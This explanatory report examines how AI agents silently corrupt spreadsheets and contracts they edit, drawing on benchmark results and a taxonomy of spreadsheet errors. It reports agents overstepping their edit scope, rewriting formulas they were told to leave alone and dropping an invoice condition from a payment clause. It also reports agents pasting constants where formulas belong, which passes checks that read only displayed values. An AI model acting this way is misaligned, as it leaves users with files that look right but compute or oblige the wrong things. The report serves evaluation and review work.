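# Detecting silent changes of meaning when AI agents edit spreadsheets and contracts

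## How workbooks and contract files store meaning, and how agents edit them

Silent semantic corruption is an unrequested change in what a document computes or obliges someone to do, with no error message or other visible sign. A person can cause it as easily as a machine. It matters more now because people give spreadsheets and contracts to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools that read and write files. Someone who did not watch the agent work then has to accept or reject the edited file.

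Ordinary office software now includes such agents. Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Excel, and in June the company was adding more agents for finance workers, according to *Microsoft is fuelling up Excel with lots more AI tools* (Hale, 2026). *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent that runs in a side panel of Excel and writes directly into the user's cells.

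Many failures are easy to see, such as a file that will not open or a cell that shows `#REF!` because its formula points to a cell that no longer exists. These take time to fix, but the reviewer knows that something went wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026), a paper on AI models that query databases, says silent failures "look like normal completions". In one of its examples, a query runs cleanly but groups the records by the wrong key. In another, the agent's explanation mentions leaving out trial accounts, but the query counts them. Silent failures also occur in documents. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents through long chains of tasks, and they describe the errors as sparse but severe. A reviewer who checks only a sample of a file could therefore miss a serious error.

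The definition covers only unrequested changes. If a manager asks an agent to raise a tax rate from 20% to 22%, every total that depends on the rate should change, and the workbook is sound. If the agent also types a fixed number over one of those totals, the workbook may print the same page today as it would have with the formula intact, but a wrong one next month.

### What a spreadsheet cell holds

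An Excel workbook in the current format is a compressed package of XML files (XML is a text format that labels each piece of content with a tag). A cell in it can hold two things at once: a formula, and the result that the formula gave when a program last calculated it. Microsoft's *Working with Formulas* illustrates this with a small sheet in which cells A1 to A5 contain the numbers 1 to 5 and A6 adds them up. The file records A6 like this:

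```
<c r="A6">
  <f>SUM(A1:A5)</f>
  <v>15</v>
</c>
```

The `f` element holds the formula and the `v` element holds its stored result, which lets a program open a large workbook without recalculating all of it. A file may omit the stored result, in which case the program that opens the workbook has to calculate it.

When a formula returns 15, the screen normally shows only the 15. A typed 15 looks identical, and so does a cell whose formula has changed but whose stored result is out of date. To see the difference, a reader has to click into the cell or switch the display to formulas, and clicking through a large range cell by cell is impractical. In the first study by Sabouri and colleagues, four of the eight participants said that computed values hid the logic.

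### How cells refer to one another

Most of a workbook's meaning lies in the references between its cells. An ordinary reference is relative: Excel treats it as a direction from the cell that contains the formula, such as "two columns to the left, same row". In the example from Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references*, copying `=B4*C4` from D4 to D5 turns it into `=B5*C5`. That is what a user wants when each row has its own price and quantity. It is not what a user wants when every row should use one tax rate in one cell. A dollar sign makes a reference absolute, so that it stays put when someone copies the formula, and the sign can lock the row, the column or both. Microsoft's *Move or copy a formula in Excel* gives the outcome for a formula that someone copies two rows down and two columns to the right:

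| Reference before copying | Locked part | Reference after copying |
|---|---|---|
| `A1` | none | `C3` |
| `$A1` | column | `$A3` |
| `A$1` | row | `C$1` |
| `$A$1` | column and row | `$A$1` |

A missing dollar sign therefore does no harm until someone copies the formula. Suppose `=B4*F1` multiplies a price by this year's tax rate, and last year's rate is in F2. Copied one row down, the formula becomes `=B5*F2`, which returns a believable number calculated at last year's rate.

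A reference can also cover more than a single cell. `A1:A5` is a range, a block of cells that a function treats together. A named range labels such a block, so a formula can read `SUM(FirstQuarterSales)` instead of `SUM(C20:C30)`. A name can also stand for a constant or another formula. Formulas can refer to other sheets in the same workbook and to other workbooks; Excel calls a reference to another workbook a link. A workbook's author can hide rows or whole sheets, often to keep lookup lists and rates out of the reader's way. Formulas still use the hidden cells they refer to, so a reviewer who scrolls through every visible sheet may never see the cell that the final figure depends on.

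### What a Word file holds

A Word document is also a zip package of XML files. The body text is in `document.xml`. According to Microsoft, Word keeps comments, style definitions, list definitions and headers in separate files. A contract that looks like one continuous text is therefore stored in separate parts, several of which matter legally.

Word splits even the plain text of a paragraph into runs, which are stretches of text with their own formatting and editing history, and it often starts a new run where the reader sees no difference. Anthropic's Word-editing instructions for its Claude models, which Smithery mirrors, include a warning that a phrase visible on the page often does not exist as one string in the XML. A search for "thirty (30) days" can therefore find nothing in a contract that contains those words.

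A tracked change is an insertion, deletion or move that the word processor records and displays so that someone can accept or reject it. Word stores tracked insertions and deletions as `w:ins` and `w:del` elements wrapped around the affected text. Deleted words stay in the file until somebody accepts the deletion. The file format does not enforce this marking, so a script can alter the text inside a run without adding either element. According to the same Anthropic instructions, this is easy to do by accident. A redline, a document that displays the differences from an earlier version, will omit such an edit if it relies on tracked changes alone.

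Word usually computes clause numbers from the list definitions and each paragraph's position instead of storing them as text, so inserting a new clause 4 renumbers everything after it. A cross-reference such as "subject to clause 7.2" may contain a field, which stores an instruction pointing to a bookmark at the target clause and the text Word displayed when it last updated the field. As with a formula and its stored result, the displayed number can be out of date, or an agent can replace the field with typed text. A typed "7.2" looks the same as the field but won't update when clauses are renumbered.

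Contracts also carry meaning that Word's file format does not represent. They rely on defined terms, usually capitalised words whose meaning one clause fixes for the whole document. If the definition of "Services" gains the words "excluding maintenance", the payment clause, the warranty and the liability cap may all change in effect although nobody has edited them. A cross-reference such as "except as provided in clause 9" also makes one promise depend on another. Software can list the cells that feed a total in a workbook, but no calculation engine follows the dependencies in a contract, so somebody has to find them by reading.

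### How an agent changes a file

The crudest method is to rewrite the whole file. The model reads the document and generates a complete new version, so any figure or sentence can change, including those that should stay the same. Fields, comments and tracked changes may also disappear if the model works from extracted text. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) observed models flattening structured documents into plain text in *DocOps*, a test of agents on office files. Rewriting can also erase other people's edits to a shared file. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a paper in order to change its title. While the agent works, a co-author revises a section. The agent then writes back the full contents it read earlier, with the new title. The title is correct and the document compiles, but the co-author's revision is lost.

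Replacing a single passage exposes less of the document to unintended changes, so in principle it should do less damage, as Laban and colleagues note. However, the basic editing tools they gave to four models did not improve the results. The agent must find the right passage, but a search will miss a phrase that Word has split across runs, and if a phrase occurs in two clauses, the search may match the wrong one. The new passage can also drop words that the old one contained. Replacing a passage does not update other places that depend on it.

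Agents commonly edit workbooks by writing a short script that uses a file library. A popular one is openpyxl, which reads and writes Excel files from Python without opening Excel. It never evaluates formulas, so after it saves a file, the formulas have no current results until another program recalculates them. Anthropic's spreadsheet instructions for Claude, in the copy at Mintlify, add a separate recalculation script for this.

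Inserting a row is more dangerous. *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells* states that openpyxl does not adjust formulas, tables or charts when rows are inserted or deleted, so whoever writes the script has to do it. Suppose a script inserts a row before row 3 of the small sheet above and puts the number 10 in it. The formula moves down to A7 but still reads `SUM(A1:A5)`. The last of the original numbers is now in A6, outside the range, so the total is 20 when it should be 25, and no error appears. Excel's own insert command would have extended the range to `A1:A6`. This is a shifted reference, a formula or clause that now points to the wrong cell, range or section. Wheeler reported the same fault in named ranges to the library's developers in *Adding or deleting rows or columns does not update cell ranges*.

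The developers document other ways the library can lose data. The `data_only` setting makes it load stored results in place of formulas. This is useful for reading, but if a script then saves the workbook, the formulas are lost and the sheet contains only constants, which look right until an input changes. According to openpyxl's *Tutorial*, shapes disappear when a script opens an existing workbook and saves it under the same name. Saving also overwrites an existing file without warning, which can destroy the baseline (the last version that a person approved, kept unaltered for comparison).

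Some overwritten formulas, those replaced by a fixed number, are deliberate. *HybridCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, includes LibreOffice Calc instructions to write literal values instead of formula strings because the library cannot supply a stored result. *MindMemOS* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, includes spreadsheet instructions that base the choice on whether a grader will check formulas or stored results. Those instructions forbid silently replacing formulas that the user asked the agent to fix. Still, writing a constant is the easy way to pass a check that reads only the displayed number, so a reviewer should expect to find some constants where formulas belong.

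An agent can instead call the application's own commands, through an add-in or by operating the program's windows. Excel then recalculates and adjusts references as it would for a human user, which avoids much of the trouble above. It will also carry out mistaken commands, such as copying the tax formula that has no dollar sign. Unsaved edits can also be lost. According to the *HybridCUA* instructions, LibreOffice's document recovery may restore the version from before the edit. Toolkits increasingly combine the methods. One from Nous Research edits through openpyxl but adds its own row insertion that updates references, then uses LibreOffice to recalculate the file.

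### What an edit has to do

An agent that edits an existing document must make the requested change, carry its consequences through, and leave everything else alone. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), from which this list is adapted, treats the first two as a single obligation. In its opening example, an analyst asks for California's January electricity total to be corrected from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. The agent has to update the workbook, a chart in the accompanying slides, and the conclusions that depend on the figure. It must not change the raw source records or the data for other states and months.

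The edit scope consists of the parts of a file that a request authorises the agent to change, including necessary consequences elsewhere. A change outside it is a collateral change. A one-word request can require changes in several files, so the goal is not the smallest possible edit. Different programs can store the same content differently, so the rest of the file does not have to match the baseline byte for byte. Wu and Wu found that an agent made a hidden sheet visible in several of the spreadsheet tasks they examined. This is a collateral change, but the workbook still computes the same results, so on its own it is not silent semantic corruption.

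Two further cases from their tests do cross that line, and a simplified version of each fits in two lines. In the workbook, the operator of the test reported that the agent had put a constant in place of an average:

```
Before: B6 contains =AVERAGE(B2:B5) and shows 25
After:  B6 contains 25 and shows 25
```

With 10, 20, 30 and 40 in the four cells above, both versions are correct. If the 40 later becomes 80, the formula gives 35 and the constant stays at 25.

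The other case involved a Word document in which the request was to change a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. In contract language the edit looks like this:

```
Before: Client shall pay within 45 days after acceptance and receipt of a compliant invoice.
After:  Client shall pay within 30 days after acceptance.
```

The new deadline is the one the user asked for, but the client now owes the money even if the supplier never sends a proper invoice. The sentence is grammatical and complete, so if the agent did not track the change, a reader needs the baseline to see that a condition is missing.

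## How often AI agents damage the files they edit

These figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, rather than from office use. In one benchmark from September 2026, about one in eight of the edits that did everything the user asked also failed a check on another part of the file, although some of those failures did no harm. In another, the strongest models of spring 2026 lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 demanding edits. Neither number is the probability that the next workbook or contract contains a silent change of meaning, because the researchers count different things as damage and many of their tasks are harder than an ordinary office request.

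### Losses over a long series of edits

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark by Laban and colleagues, uses round trips to score thousands of edits without needing a written correct answer for each one. A model makes an edit and then, in a fresh session, reverses it. If it makes no mistakes, the original document comes back. In one example, the model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. If an entry is missing or different after the merge, the model made a mistake in at least one of the two edits.

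A separate program for each type of document compares the result with the original. The program for recipes bases 40% of the score on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. It ignores a change from 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg but lowers the score if 200 g becomes 800 g.

The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, from accounting to crystallography, and uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that it does not need. Each run takes one document through ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Averaged over all 19 models, the documents lost half their content. The three best models lost 25% on average:

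| Model | Content intact after 2 interactions | Content intact after 20 | Runs with a critical failure after 2 | Runs with a critical failure after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

A critical failure is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip. These failures account for 81% to 86% of these three models' total losses. In many other rounds the document came back almost intact, and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had no critical failure. Several good files in a row therefore give a reviewer little reason to trust the next one.

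The columns for two interactions, an edit and its reversal, are the most relevant to someone who reviews a file after a single request. At that point, the three models had lost 3% to 6% of the content on average, and between one run in 15 and one run in 7 contained a critical failure. Most of these edits reorganise a document, so a change to one clause should carry less risk. In a separate analysis of one model, GPT 5.2 scored slightly worse on tasks that involved splitting and merging than on tasks with local changes to text.

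Stronger models' errors are also harder to see. Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries or recipe steps, before and after a round trip. They classed missing elements as deletion and the rest of the loss as corruption, meaning elements that are present but wrong. A reviewer may well notice that a ledger has shrunk from 300 entries to 250, but will probably need the baseline to see that a few amounts have changed in a ledger that still has all 300. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss in two weak models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% in the two Claude 4.6 models. The difference between models was smaller when the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type.

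Agents damaged larger documents more. With GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens kept 91% of their content over 20 interactions, while documents of about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a medium-sized contract, kept 60%. GPT 5.4's final score was also lower with irrelevant files present (71.5%) than without them (77.8%). GPT 5.2 did somewhat worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured text, which suggests that contracts may be at greater risk.

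Four models were also tested with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 interactions, they scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, though GPT 5.4 fell by only 3 points, to 68.3%. One reason for the lower scores is that the models often did not use the tools to make small, targeted changes. GPT 4.1 wrote out file contents directly in 75% of cases and used only code in 10%, while GPT 5.4 split its work almost evenly between the two methods. The models also had to read two to five times as much input with tools, and long inputs tend to make them less accurate.

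All the documents in DELEGATE-52 are plain text, so the benchmark cannot detect damage to hidden sheets, tracked changes or cross-reference fields. A round trip also cannot show which of its two edits caused an error. In about one step in six, the model completed only part of the instruction. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so some scores may be too high. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and warns against reading it as a measure of task success. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but gives no figures.

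Newer models have since replaced the ones in the table, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the test on them. They may do much better, since the score for OpenAI's GPT models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the releases of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4.

### Correct edits that also change something else

Unlike DELEGATE-52, OfficeEditBench (Wu and Wu) separately scores whether a model did what the user asked. It has 170 tasks on Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. Target checks test the requested change and its necessary consequences, and preservation checks test that content outside the edit scope is the same as in the baseline. A file meets the strict standard only if it passes every check.

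They tested OpenAI's Codex, ByteDance's Doubao and an office agent called WorkBuddy. On the 50 easy tasks, which ask for small changes to one file, Codex met the strict standard 42 times, WorkBuddy 43 times and Doubao 29 times. On the 70 medium tasks, Codex met it 44 times, WorkBuddy 37 times and Doubao 35 times.

For a reviewer, the most useful cases are those in which the requested change was entirely correct, because these are the files that a quick look would approve. The records allow a count for two of the products:

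| Product and level | Files that passed every target check | Of these, files that failed another check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, easy | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Codex, medium | 49 | 5 | 10% |
| WorkBuddy, easy | 45 | 2 | 4% |
| WorkBuddy, medium | 45 | 8 | 18% |

Together that is 23 of 189 files, or 12%. The share with silent semantic corruption must be lower, because all eight of Codex's failures on easy tasks were the harmless kind described earlier, in which a hidden sheet became visible. Some of the failures on medium tasks also concern the file's structure, not its content.

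Other files failed more seriously. The workbook where a constant replaced an average had the right numbers and chart, but its result no longer updated when the source data changed. In the contract that lost its invoice condition, WorkBuddy had left the condition out of both the paragraph and a table that restated the payment terms. Because the two agreed, a reviewer who checked the document for consistency would have found nothing wrong.

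In a third file, WorkBuddy changed too little. The user wanted a report to count flights as delayed from 15 minutes onwards. WorkBuddy corrected the rule, but the summary and a table still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time, so the report now contradicts itself. Those passages were within the edit scope, so this is a missed edit rather than a collateral change.

No product met the strict standard on any of the 50 hard tasks. Each task requires coordinated changes to a workbook, a presentation and a Word document, with at least 160,000 spreadsheet rows and 86 pages of text. The products delivered a complete set of files that opened correctly in 145 of 150 attempts, so checking that files open reveals almost nothing about the quality of the edit. None of the 145 sets passed all its target checks, which test the requested changes, so every set would have fallen short even if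 it had preserved everything else. Word text outside the request also failed its check in 128 sets, and spreadsheet content outside the request failed in 112. Wu and Wu warn that these numbers count failed checks and don't measure how serious each change was.

Jiang and colleagues found the same decline with difficulty in DocOps, which has 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in Codex with Anthropic's document-editing instructions, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over the different ways of running it, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of tasks that needed a single simple edit and 23.7% of those that drew on several documents. Excel had the highest pass rate of the four formats on simple edits and the lowest on long tasks within one file, where it averaged 5.8% over all models and setups, compared with 20.3% for Word. The researchers attribute this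 to local mistakes spreading through a workbook, because its formulas, references and sheets depend on one another.

One kind of failure they describe is destructive editing, in which an agent makes the local change but breaks something in the file's structure, such as a formula, a validation rule, a table or a bookmark. This was common, but agents more often produced a plausible file without checking its underlying contents, for example by leaving static numbers where the task required formulas. Missing files, timeouts and incomplete edits also count as failures, so the 67.1% does not mean that agents damaged the other third of the files.

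The tools an agent could use to edit the file greatly affected how many tasks it passed. GPT-5.5 passed only 13.8% of the tasks when it was limited to a fixed set of document commands and could not write its own scripts. In Codex, it passed 64.8%, and adding Anthropic's instructions raised that to only 67.1%, a gain of about five tasks.

### Whether strict scoring overstates the harm

Strict scoring overstates the harm in some cases, because it treats an unhidden sheet and a missing contract term alike. OfficeEditBench also counted some correct edits as failures. In one presentation, Codex put the exact approved electricity total into a chart, but the check rejected it because the reference answer contained a rounded figure 23 megawatt-hours higher. Another check rejected a slide note for lacking a particular Chinese phrase, although the note correctly left out four cancelled flights. The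 operator of the WorkBuddy tests blamed five failed Word files on renumbered style identifiers, which a reader might never notice. Wu and Wu could not confirm that explanation.

Partial credit has the opposite fault of scoring damaged files too highly. To test their scoring, Wu and Wu took 50 files in which the requested change was correct and planted an unrelated change in each. The strict standard rejected all 50, but partial credit gave them an average of 90 points out of 100. The workbook with the constant in place of an average scored 77.

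An average can also hide differences between agents. On the 20 easy Excel tasks, Codex and WorkBuddy both averaged 96 points, but Codex lost 10 points on each of eight tasks by making the hidden sheet visible, while WorkBuddy lost 80 points on a single task. To decide whether to accept or reject a file, a reviewer needs to know which check failed and what changed, not just a pass rate or point score.

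Jiang and colleagues also tested their checks with seeded errors, which are errors planted to measure detection. They made 180 damaged versions of 36 files that had passed, with faults such as wrong content, broken structure, altered protected text and corrupted files. The checks caught 174 of them, a detection rate of 96.7%. A doctoral student then reviewed 128 of the checks' decisions on the agents' own files and agreed with 122. The six disagreements were three wrong passes and three wrong failures, so the checks do not appear to favour passing or failing files.

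That is better support than OfficeEditBench has, since nobody has yet judged its results independently. But seeded errors only show how well a check catches the kinds of fault its designers thought of, and agents may produce others. The sample of real decisions partly makes up for this limitation.

### Workbooks that are mostly right

Strict scoring is especially hard on large tasks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) contains 321 tasks written by finance professionals. On average, a workbook has 12 sheets and the agent has to change 594 cells. The researchers report the share of those target cells that end up with the correct value, and separately the share of tasks in which every cell of the workbook is correct, including those that the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall result:

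| Type of task | Target cells correct | Whole workbook correct |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a simple template | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Financial modelling | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 50.38% | 12.00% |

Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. A financial modelling task requires about 1,165 changes. If an agent got each one right with a probability of 99.9%, and mistakes were independent of one another, it would still produce a perfect workbook only 31% of the time:

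$$0.999^{1165} \approx 0.31$$

Mistakes cluster in some workbooks rather than occurring independently. About a third of the workbooks were perfect, but almost none would have been if each target cell had independently had an 89.69% chance of being correct. In the other two thirds, an average of about 84% of the target cells were still correct, which follows from the two percentages in the table. A reviewer who checked five random target cells in one of those workbooks would have a fair chance of finding no mistakes.

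A workbook fails in the same way whether the agent got a target cell wrong or altered a cell it should not have touched, so the gap does not measure collateral change. The researchers also note that exact matching can reject correct solutions that are written differently.

Many people will ask an agent to go through a workbook and fix what is wrong, and the debugging tasks are the closest to that request. The finance professionals planted errors in workbooks with an average of 21 sheets and did not tell the agent which cells contained them. Claude Opus 4.6 completely restored 12 of 100 workbooks. In one of the failures, it found all three places where a workbook modelling the tyre company Monro counted an amount twice. It fixed two but left the third because it had decided to fix only clear errors and had wrongly grouped this one with some doubtful ones.

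Some attempts made the workbook worse, rather than only leaving errors unrepaired. In one task, an agent had to correct font colours in a 13-sheet valuation of the software company Atlassian. The colours showed whether a cell held a typed input, a calculation or a link to another sheet. The agent left the incorrect colours in place and rewrote formulas outside the task. In cell C90, which only needed a blue font, it changed the value from -0.3 to 0.3. It did this despite instructions to "strictly avoid altering any cells that already contain values" unless the task required it, so a written warning is evidently not enough to keep an agent within the edit scope.

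Other mistakes produced believable numbers in the right place. In a model of Procter & Gamble, the agent calculated the ratio of debt to equity by copying the numerator of a neighbouring formula. That numerator included both short-term and long-term borrowing, but this ratio should have used only long-term borrowing. One resulting cell showed 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. A reader would have to know the company or open the formula to notice the error.

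In a banking model, the agent wrote formulas from general knowledge of finance without checking how the workbook was laid out. Only 3 of about 73 target cells were correct. It also filled cells that other formulas had treated as empty, and one of those formulas then returned an error, which a reviewer could at least notice. The researchers sorted the failed attempts by cause and found two main ones. The agent had not inspected enough of the workbook, or it had chosen the wrong cells to change.

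Four of the add-ins and office products that most people would use did no better than the leading models running in the researchers' own setup. Human operators ran the four products on 30 of the harder tasks, and Claude for Excel had the highest accuracy, 15.4%.

### Correct values from bad formulas

*SpreadsheetBench 2* scores target cells by their computed values, so a constant gets the same credit as a formula that returns the same number. This method can also miss a formula that covers the wrong range if its result happens to be correct.

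Both faults have occurred in practice. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building complete financial workbooks from a written scenario. In one task, the agent had to repeatedly add up the previous four quarters to get a company's earnings over the last twelve months. Claude Web shifted the range by one quarter. The answer was still right because the quarterly figures were close together, but it would be wrong if one quarter differed sharply from the next. In another task, a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, the same agent calculated the results outside Excel and pasted the correct numbers in as constants.

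These mistakes matter because managers use financial models to see how the return changes under different assumptions, such as a lower growth rate or a higher interest rate. Yen and colleagues therefore had an AI model grade the formulas and layout as well as the answers, and it caught both mistakes.

Another defence is to try the same solution on different data. *SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues), the predecessor of the benchmark above, collected 912 questions from Excel forums and prepared about three test workbooks for each. A constant that is correct in one workbook will usually be wrong in another. OfficeEditBench's recalculation test applied the same idea by changing an input and checking that the outputs changed correctly. That test exposed the constant that had replaced the average.

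### Scores for newer models

Most scores for more recent models measure how well an agent builds a workbook. In the tests by Yen and colleagues, agents using Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, followed closely by those using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these agents fell short of basic professional standards, and results dropped sharply when a task needed more than a few calculations in sequence. Agents in these tests start without an approved workbook, so they have nothing to damage. A high score shows that an agent can write sound formulas, but not that it leaves other people's formulas unchanged.

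The original benchmark by Ma and colleagues mainly tests whether an agent can carry out a single request from a forum user, and its listed top score is 70.48%. Its successor penalises changes to cells that should stay the same, but its published results date from March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with 34.89% overall.

Wu and Wu report the most recent figures with separate preservation checks. Codex, running a model listed in their records as gpt-6-sol, met the strict standard on 86 of the 120 easy and medium tasks. That result measures the whole product, including the software through which the model reads and writes files. Wu and Wu also did not give the three products the same limits on time or cost, and some of the results come from retries. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a newer model by itself preserves files better than an older one.

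## Spreadsheet errors that leave the sheet looking right

Agents make many of the same spreadsheet errors that people do. Researchers have studied human spreadsheet errors since the 1980s and usually sort them by cause. But a reviewer has only the finished file, and needs to know what each kind of error looks like there.

### How researchers classify errors

The best-known classification of spreadsheet errors, by Raymond Panko and Richard Halverson (1996), separates quantitative errors, which make a final figure wrong, from qualitative errors, which don't yet but may later. In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Panko says the most common qualitative error is typing a number into a formula instead of a cell reference. For example, `=B4*0.2` is correct while the tax rate is 20%, but it will still use 20% after someone updates the rate elsewhere.

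Panko and Halverson split quantitative errors into three kinds. A mechanical error is a slip, such as mistyping a number or clicking on the wrong cell. A logic error is a formula that uses the wrong method or expresses the right one incorrectly. An omission leaves out something the model needs. When 82 people each built a projected income statement, 41% of their errors were mechanical, 28% were logic errors and 21% were omissions.

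Later work revised these groups. Panko divided mechanical errors into slips of the hand and lapses of memory, which were about equally common in the 82 income statements. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) replaces omissions with modelling errors, a wider group covering any fault in a spreadsheet's overall design. In *Classification of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), Rajalingham, Chadwick and Knight set out a rival scheme, which they first presented in 2000, that separates the errors of the person who builds a spreadsheet from those of the people who use it afterwards.

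That distinction matters because the 1996 classification overlooked overwritten formulas. Panko and Halverson studied people building and inspecting spreadsheets, but people usually type over formulas later. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) cites a survey that found overwritten formulas in about 30% of an Australian mining company's spreadsheets. *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016) lists overwriting a formula as a failure of control, alongside unauthorised changes and the use of wrong versions. For someone reviewing an agent's edit, treating it as a control failure is more useful than treating it as a typing mistake.

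An auditor often cannot tell from a file what caused an error. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 25 spreadsheets in use at five organisations. When they found a wrong formula, they could rarely tell whether its author had typed carelessly, misunderstood the subject or misunderstood Excel, or whether a later user had changed it. In an early experiment, three people added expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them, and Panko and Halverson disagreed about how to classify the error. One called it a logic error and the other a mechanical one.

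Powell and colleagues confirmed 117 errors with the people who built the spreadsheets, and 47 of them had no effect on the results. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Such a formula can start giving wrong answers as soon as one of the two cells changes. Some builders already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" and had left it because the answer was correct.

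### Ten errors and their traces

Ten kinds of error deserve a reviewer's attention after an agent has edited a workbook. Each can leave believable figures and no error message:

| Error | Why the sheet looks right | Trace in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten formula | The number may equal the formula's last result | A constant in a row or column of formulas |
| Shifted reference | The wrong cell may hold a similar number | A reference that does not match the label beside its target |
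| Range that stops short | The total or average is still believable | Data just outside the first or last cell of the range |
| Lost absolute reference | The original formula is correct; only its copies are wrong | A reference to a fixed rate that moves from row to row |
| Partial sort | Every value is genuine, and column totals stay the same | Records whose fields no longer match the baseline |
| Sign or unit error | The digits are correct | An item that moves the total the wrong way, or is 100 or 1,000 times too large |
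| Number stored as text | The cell displays the expected digits | A text type in the file, and often left alignment |
| Redirected name or link | The formula reads exactly as before | A new address in the workbook's list of names or links |
| Altered hidden cell | No visible input has changed | A difference from the baseline on a hidden sheet, row or column |
| Stale stored result | The number was right before the last change | A result that changes on recalculation |

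According to Panko, people usually overwrite a formula because they mistake its cell for an input cell and type in the current figure. Agents more often paste in a result they calculated elsewhere. Yen and colleagues saw this tendency in the Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT and in ChatGPT Pro, as well as in Claude Web's trading simulation. A constant among formulas is not always an error, since people sometimes replace a forecast with the actual figure on purpose.

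Any scripted change to a sheet's layout can shift references. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents to use spreadsheets, describes an agent that had to delete every column whose heading contained "/description". Its script deleted each matching column as soon as it found one. If such a script works from left to right, deleting column C moves the old column D into its place. The script then goes on to the new column D and never checks the old one.

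People also put rows in the wrong place. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) describes an Excel file for distributing state education money in California. One row had shifted, and Sutter County received about $105 million instead of $25 million. The county noticed the extra money and returned it.

A formula misses data that someone adds just outside its range. Suppose a total reads `=SUM(B2:B7)` and someone adds a row directly below row 7. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Excel, Google Sheets and Apple's Numbers all leave the new row out of the total, although Excel displays a warning. A script can also find the wrong last row of data. The instructions in *MindMemOS* warn that openpyxl's row count may include empty rows that contain only formatting.

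The most famous short range is in a 2010 study by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economic growth falls sharply once public debt passes 90% of GDP. Governments cited the finding to justify austerity. Thorne and Collins recount that Herndon, Ash and Pollin later obtained the spreadsheet and found that a formula for an average left out five countries. Missing rows are harder to notice in an average than in a total, because the average of fewer countries is still a believable growth rate. The critics also disputed other parts of the study's method.

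Losing an absolute reference can produce an obvious error. In an example from Coblenz and colleagues, the formula `=A2*B2` uses an exchange rate in A2. When a user copies the formula down a row, it becomes `=A3*B3`. A3 is empty, so the result is 0, which is easy to spot. The error stays hidden only if A3 holds another plausible rate, such as last year's. Yen and colleagues point out that flagging every relative reference to a fixed rate would raise false alarms, because users will never copy some of those formulas.

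In a partial sort, the values stay in the sheet but end up beside the wrong records. If someone sorts a list of names without the payments beside them, the payment count and total stay the same, but people would receive each other's money. In 2023, Virginia's alcohol authority ran a lottery with more than 40,000 entries after sorting only part of the data, according to Thorne and Collins. An agent's script could make the same error by sorting only the columns it had loaded. This is an inference from how such scripts work. The benchmarks do not count partial sorts separately.

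A wrong sign changes a total by twice the amount of the item. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left the minus sign off a net capital loss of $1.3 billion, and the fund's estimated payout changed by $2.6 billion. Fidelity had to withdraw a dividend it had promised shareholders. An agent in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a later version of the benchmark by Yen and colleagues, recorded a payroll-tax payment as money coming in. A reviewer has to know the sheet's convention before judging a sign, because adding costs is correct if they appear as negative numbers. The reviewer also has to check the units, because 1,200,000 in a column of thousands means 1.2 billion.

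Excel may include a number stored as text in one formula and ignore it in another. Suppose A1 and A2 contain the numbers 100 and 200, and A3 contains 300 as text. `=SUM(A1:A3)` skips the text and returns 300, while `=A1+A2+A3` converts it and returns 600. Panko mentions software for tax auditors that checks whether someone has deliberately lowered a column total by turning a number into text and aligning it to the right. An agent could store a number as text by accident if its script wrote the number inside quotation marks, but how often this happens is unknown.

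A formula that uses names or links can change meaning while its text stays the same. `=B4*TaxRate` reads the same whether `TaxRate` refers to this year's rate or last year's. A script that inserts rows without updating names can cause this. Sorting can too, because in Excel and Google Sheets a name moves with its cell when someone cuts and pastes the cell, but stays at the same address when someone sorts the rows.

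Hidden cells cause a similar problem. If an agent searches a workbook for a rate and edits it on a hidden sheet, the visible totals change even though every visible input stays the same.

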